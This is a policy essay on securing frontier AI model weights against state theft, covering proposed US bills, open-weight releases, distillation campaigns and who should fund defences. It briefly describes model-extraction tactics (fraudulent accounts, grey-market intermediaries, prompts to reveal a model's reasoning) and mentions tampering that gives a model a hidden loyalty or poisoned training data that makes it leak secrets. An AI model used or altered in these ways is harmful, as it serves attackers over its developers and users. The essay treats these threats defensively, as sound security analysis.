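An open developer may finish a model and then not release it, either because tests reveal a dangerous ability or because a law prevents it. It then has to protect the weights for as long as they are worth stealing, just as a closed developer does. A small developer that had planned to keep the weights secret for two months might have nowhere safe to store them, and deleting the model could be its cheapest option.

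The FRONTIER Act does not prohibit open release, but releasing weights is among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and a public report. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Department could also suspend deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Such an order could stop a planned release but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

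The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, could do more to stop developers from releasing open models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension. Release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. The developer would have to guard the weights for longer because of the review. If the agency recommended against publishing them, the developer would face a closed company's costs without having planned for them.

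Another bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, which open-source developers cannot do for copies on other people's computers. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests that would exempt most small developers. The bill would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

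A strict security standard would also put pressure on open releases, even if it didn't cover them. If a government makes one company spend hundreds of millions of dollars to protect a model from foreign spies, that money is wasted as soon as another company publishes an equally good model. The government would then have to relax the standard or restrict such releases.

Such a restriction would affect even startups that never train a large model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that opponents of SB 1047 feared companies like Meta would close their models to avoid liability, leaving nothing for startups that couldn't afford to train their own. Those startups could turn to open models from elsewhere, including China, but MeriTalk also describes a bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would stop federal agencies from buying software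 that relies on Chinese open-weight models.

### What "nonpublic" leaves out

The FRONTIER Act's security clause protects only "nonpublic model weights", so a developer has no duty to guard weights it has published. The bill does not define "nonpublic", so it is unclear, for example, whether the clause still applies after a developer gives its weights to 200 approved researchers and one of them posts the file online. The developer did not choose to publish the file, but guarding the original no longer achieves anything.

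The bill requires developers to report unauthorised access or changes to model weights, and it does not limit this duty to "nonpublic" weights. For a published model this usually makes no difference, because the licence allows people to download and change it. But if the licence forbids certain changes, such as removing safeguards, the bill, read literally, would require the developer to report those changes even when a stranger makes them on his own computer. A short clarification in the rules could fix this.

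The security clause also covers only weights. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) mentions theft by a "covered nation" and the copying of "other nonpublic model information". A security duty with similar wording could affect open-weight developers more, because many publish their weights but keep their training data and methods secret.

### Zuckerberg's argument for publishing

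In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter defending open models. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* quotes its passage on foreign espionage. Zuckerberg argued that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would not work and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies. He wrote that America's adversaries "are great at espionage", that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy, and that most technology companies were far from making it harder.

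In this argument, Zuckerberg accepts that the attacker is skilled but disputes the value of defending against him. It is a version of the claim that theft cannot be prevented, but he used it to support publishing models, not to oppose a particular security clause.

The argument for publishing a model depends on how likely a state is to steal it if it stays closed. Let p be that probability, D the harm if the state gets the model, and B the benefit that publication brings to the developer's own country and its allies. Keeping the model closed prevents an expected harm of (1 − p)D but gives up B. Suppose D is 10 and B is 3. If p is 0.9, secrecy prevents only 1 unit of harm and gives up 3 units of benefit, so publishing is better. If stronger security cuts p to 0.3, secrecy prevents 7 units of harm, which outweighs the lost benefit.

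Zuckerberg's conclusion therefore holds only while theft remains very likely, and developers can make it less likely. A thief needs access to the weights to copy them onto a thumb drive, and RAND's SL3 would deny most employees that access. Poor security at technology companies is also a reason to improve it. The calculation somewhat favours Zuckerberg, because theft takes time and may give the model to only one state, whereas publication gives it to every state and criminal group at once.

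His case is stronger for models that would do little harm if a state had them. If D is 2 and B is 3, publishing is better even if theft is impossible. Siegler reads another part of the letter as saying that AI is no different from a search engine in terms of safety, because it provides the same information in another form. That may have been roughly true of some open models in 2024, but it becomes less plausible as models learn to carry out cyberattacks or do research themselves.

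Maginative replies that Meta kept the training data for its Llama models secret, which suggests that the company saw a strategic advantage in secrecy. Meta therefore didn't apply its case for openness to everything it owned. But it may have been worried only about competitors, whom the law deters more effectively than it deters spies, so the secrecy doesn't show that Meta thought it could keep secrets from a state.

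The argument also suited Meta's business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses fewer sales by giving a model away than a company that charges for access would, and it doesn't have to guard a model it has published. Zuckerberg has since become more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Any leading model that Meta keeps closed will need the kind of protection that he said most technology companies lacked.

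## Can the state threat be disputed on its merits?

Someone who would not have to pay for the defences could still doubt that companies should be required to protect frontier model weights against states. There is little public evidence that states have stolen such weights, and there are serious arguments that the effort would do more good elsewhere or that taxpayers should fund it.

### The evidence by late 2026

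A foreign rival can steal a model's weights, obtain the know-how behind it, or distil it by training on its outputs. The public evidence is strongest for distillation and weakest for theft of weights.

The most detailed official warning is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They also spread their requests over pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA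 warns* (2026).

Developers have reported similar campaigns. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google found one group of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

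The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of these campaigns, not that it ran them, and China rejects the accusations. Some details in the advisory also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The advisory may be mixing up different versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy casts more doubt on the advisory's precise lists than on its general claim. American developers had already made that claim, though they have a commercial interest in it.

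There is also evidence of stolen know-how. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models, and OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The case therefore shows that a laboratory was vulnerable, but not that a state attacked it.

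Google's view of state hackers changed during 2026. In February, its *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) stated that the company had not seen advanced persistent threats attack frontier models directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that by September, Google's researchers had concluded that attackers ranging from state-sponsored spies to extortion gangs increasingly targeted private AI research and models between April and June. SecurityBrief US reports that the thefts Google described included models, prompts and source code from organisations in health care, government, media and technology. Most such organisations do not train frontier models. Google also sells security services, so it gains when customers worry about hackers.

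None of these warnings, prosecutions or disclosures confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article from around the start of October 2026, that few thefts of model weights are known. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley and the subject of the article, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Full answers from the companies would be better evidence than anything now public.

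How much the lack of a confirmed theft means depends on how often such thefts become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen frontier weights. The lack of news should lower that estimate to 44 percent if the public had a one-in-five chance of hearing about a theft, and to 17 percent if the chance was four in five. A duty to report unauthorised access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would make a lack of reported thefts more reassuring.

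Strong defences do not explain the lack of confirmed thefts. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. States may not have tried hard, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded without anyone finding out or saying so.

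### Can anyone keep out a top intelligence service?

A sceptic who bears no compliance costs could sincerely agree with the forum post against SB 1047 that nobody can keep out a patient and dedicated attacker. The sceptic could also argue that companies will refuse the strictest isolation, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent, so a demanding standard would produce paperwork without protecting the weights.

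An imperfect defence can still be useful because it can delay the thief. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a spy who needs six months to steal a newly released model will get nothing better than what anyone can download by then. However, a spy who keeps his access can take the next model as soon as it is finished, so delay helps much more if the developer also finds and removes the intruder.

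Detection works best alongside a limit on outgoing data. At the limit of 10 kilobytes a second from the earlier example, a developer that catches the thief after a month has lost only about 1 percent of a two-terabyte model. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief would already have copied the whole model, so detection would come too late to save the weights. The government would still learn that its lead was gone, which matters for decisions about export controls or defence.

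Better security also makes each attempt more expensive. Suppose a foreign service has $100 million to spend on stealing models, and each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success.

| Cost of one attempt | Attempts it can afford | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 89% |
| $25 million | 4 | 59% |
| $50 million | 2 | 36% |

In this example, the defences help only by making the service run out of money sooner. They do not make any single attempt less likely to succeed. A state willing to spend ten times as much can cancel this benefit, but it will have less money and fewer skilled people for its other operations.

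Break-in tests could settle part of this dispute. The sceptic would be right that the extra protection is wasted if government teams could steal weights from a strictly protected site about as quickly and cheaply as from an ordinary one, but wrong if they needed years or if guards and alarms caught them. The tests would also expose companies that had adopted a weak substitute. There are no such results yet for RAND's design for an SL5 data centre, because it still needs a prototype.

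The argument may justify a standard below SL5, or one that does not punish a company for failing to stop a state's top-priority operation, but it does not justify ignoring states' routine operations.

### Are weights what a state should want most?

A second sceptic might accept that states can steal weights but doubt that they need to. A state could learn the developer's methods, distil its models, or wait a few months for a comparable open model. If those routes are easy, securing the weights blocks only one of several ways to get similar capabilities.

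Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide good evidence for the part about methods in their RAND study of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that stole methods two years ahead of its own could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. For a country short of advanced chips, this could be worth more than a copy of one model. The country could also use the methods to train later models, whereas a stolen model soon becomes outdated.

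Methods are also harder to guard. The RAND researchers list 44 ways to steal them, most of which also work against weights. Six are new:

- hiring or pressing former employees
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- planting training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets

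The researchers held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts in AI and security. The experts worried most about spies who work through people. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords and deceiving employees, as feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are judgements about what attackers could do and don't measure how often such attacks have happened.

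Distillation doesn't require a break-in. The US agencies claim that it lets Chinese companies develop models much faster and at lower cost. The RAND researchers point out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power, partly thanks to distillation. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million understates the effort because it leaves out earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

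The case for protecting weights is stronger than this comparison suggests. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately and also work out some of the methods used to build it. RAND's recommendations for protecting methods build on its recommendations for weights, so a developer has to secure its models adequately before adding the measures for methods. The leaking of methods is therefore a reason to increase security spending or reallocate it, but not to leave the weights exposed.

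A developer can also interfere with distillation in progress by varying the model's answers, showing less of its reasoning, or secretly sending suspicious accounts to a weaker model, as Help Net Security explains. The developer can't do any of this once a thief has the weights.

Distillation and open models are also poor substitutes for an unreleased model. Outsiders cannot prompt a model that only employees can use, and comparisons of public models do not include it. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before release, and open models take another four months to catch up, a rival that stole the model on the first day would be ten months ahead of what it could download. This head start would be most valuable if the model was automating AI research, the situation that most worries Thiergart and colleagues.

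The four-month lag may depend on distillation. The agencies say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If American companies learn to block distillation, open models could fall further behind and closed weights would become more valuable to steal, which would weaken the case for relaxing weight security.

However, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of the victim's country's technological advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag. For a model already on sale, an estimate of years is probably too high if anyone can download an equally good model within about four months. The larger estimate is plausible only if the stolen model is unreleased, the theft exposes a long-lasting technical secret, or it happens when a lead of a few months is decisive.

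The size of the lag after developers tighten their defences against distillation would be useful evidence, as would the behaviour of foreign services. If these services keep trying to steal weights when easier routes are open, they presumably think the weights offer something extra. The sceptic's case becomes stronger if they target researchers and their documents instead.

This argument does support a lower standard for some models. A government could require strict protection while a model is clearly ahead of every published model, and relax it once one catches up. That would save money on older models without exempting the most valuable ones. But developers might have to spend much of the saving on protecting their methods, which disrupts research more than protecting weights does.

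### Should ordinary security come first?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision of its security promises, doubts that preventing theft should be the first priority. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he distinguishes between confidentiality (keeping attackers from learning a company's secrets) and integrity (keeping them from sabotaging its systems, for instance by giving a model a hidden loyalty to someone else).

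Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make their weights impossible to steal, a state can still steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains little until all ten are secure. Protecting only three companies against sabotage would still be very useful, because if an attacker tampered with the other seven companies' models, three would still work as they should and customers could switch to them.

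Suppose an attacker has an independent 70 percent chance of success at each company, and three companies reduce theirs to 5 percent.

| | No company improves | Three companies improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state steals at least one model | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Average number of companies that escape sabotage | 3 | About 5 |

A company that must act alone would therefore achieve more by preventing sabotage. This conclusion, like Anthropic's argument against acting alone, depends on the models being about equally good.

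Karnofsky also thinks a focus on weights can crowd out routine security work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he worries that Anthropic's push for a few measures, such as limits on outgoing data, led it to neglect the "unsexy" task of making many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. The RAND experts' ratings support him, since the experts judged that even weak attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need a secret software flaw if a stolen password will do. According to Infosecurity Magazine, criminals already collect and sell login details for AI tools.

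Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded the company and is its president. But someone with no such stake could make the same argument. He also does not use it to dismiss the risk of theft, and still calls protecting model weights extremely important.

His example of ten companies is a stronger argument against a single company's promise than against a law. If weight security helps only once all ten companies have it, the obvious solution is a rule that binds all ten. Such a rule would still not cover foreign developers or domestic ones below its thresholds.

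Routine security and defence against states also overlap. A developer has to fix its passwords and configurations before it can claim SL4. Preventing sabotage by a state requires many of the same measures as preventing theft, as Karnofsky acknowledges, and a spy with enough access to alter the weights can often copy them too. A company that prepared only for criminals would be vulnerable to both sabotage and theft by states.

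Records of real intrusions would help show how to divide the money. If most attacks on AI developers begin with a stolen password or an unpatched program, Karnofsky's priorities are right for now. If intruders mostly bribe engineers or tamper with hardware, routine security work will not stop them. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act could supply these records if developers had to explain how each intruder got in.

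At most, the argument justifies letting a single company protect its weights to a lower standard for a limited time while it fixes more basic problems. The argument does not justify a smaller security budget. A developer that makes it should be able to name the other security work it is paying for and show that this work is getting done.

### Who should pay for defence against states?

Governments usually fund defence against foreign powers through taxes because it protects everyone, including people who would not pay voluntarily. The same reasoning could apply to guarding frontier models against foreign spies, since much of the harm from a theft might fall on people outside the companies. According to Alper, Khanna wrote to the companies that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of firms. That is a reason to involve the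 public, but it does not settle who should pay.

The companies and some independent experts want the government to do more. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on weaknesses in the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic responded that protecting advanced models was a matter of national security that required companies and governments to work together, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*. It also acknowledged that it needed to invest more itself. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports that security experts attributed the weaknesses to cost, competitive pressure and a lack of government involvement.

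The best reply is that the developer creates the target and profits from it. A chemical company pays for the fence around its plant even though the fence mainly protects the neighbours. If taxpayers covered the cost of securing AI models, they would be subsidising some of the world's most valuable companies, and developers would have less reason to consider the danger before building a model.

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the question of who pays for security can be separated from how much to buy. In the earlier invented example, the company would spend $216 million a year on security, although the best amount for society was $900 million. The company bears a tenth of the total loss, so if the government pays nine-tenths of the cost of security, the company will choose $900 million of security a year.

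| Arrangement | Total security spending | Company pays | Taxpayers pay | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law and no subsidy | 216 | 216 | 0 | 6% |
| Law requires the full amount | 900 | 900 | 0 | 2% |
| Government pays 90% | 900 | 90 | 810 | 2% |

The law and the subsidy provide the same protection but differ in who pays for it. Who should pay is a question of fairness, not of how dangerous foreign spies are.

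A subsidy would need close supervision. A developer that pays only a tenth of each bill has little reason to look for a cheaper contractor, and it could label ordinary computing equipment as security spending. Money also does not make up for slower research. UDN reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who is now research director at IAPS, told the Financial Times that the measures would slow companies down and have a real economic cost.

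The case for public help is strongest where only the government can provide what a developer needs, such as classified assessments of foreign spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that some of the strictest measures for protecting methods may be impossible without government help. But a developer needs no secret information to remove unnecessary copies of its weights or limit employees' access to them. A sensible division would have the government supply intelligence, vetting and expert testing, and developers pay for the protections they can put in place themselves.

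Better estimates of who would suffer from a theft could shift this division. If nearly all the harm would fall on the public, a large subsidy would be easier to justify, although a legal duty could achieve the same protection. If developers would bear most of the harm through lost sales, they should be willing to pay for most of the defences. Evidence that a profitable developer could reach SL4 without falling behind would also weaken the claim that it needs public money.

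This argument is a reason for someone else to pay for security, but not to lower the standard. It also does not excuse a developer from protecting its weights before the government agrees to do the work. Nevo's proposal for a government programme to build SL5 facilities would move much of the cost to taxpayers while keeping the strictest level of protection.
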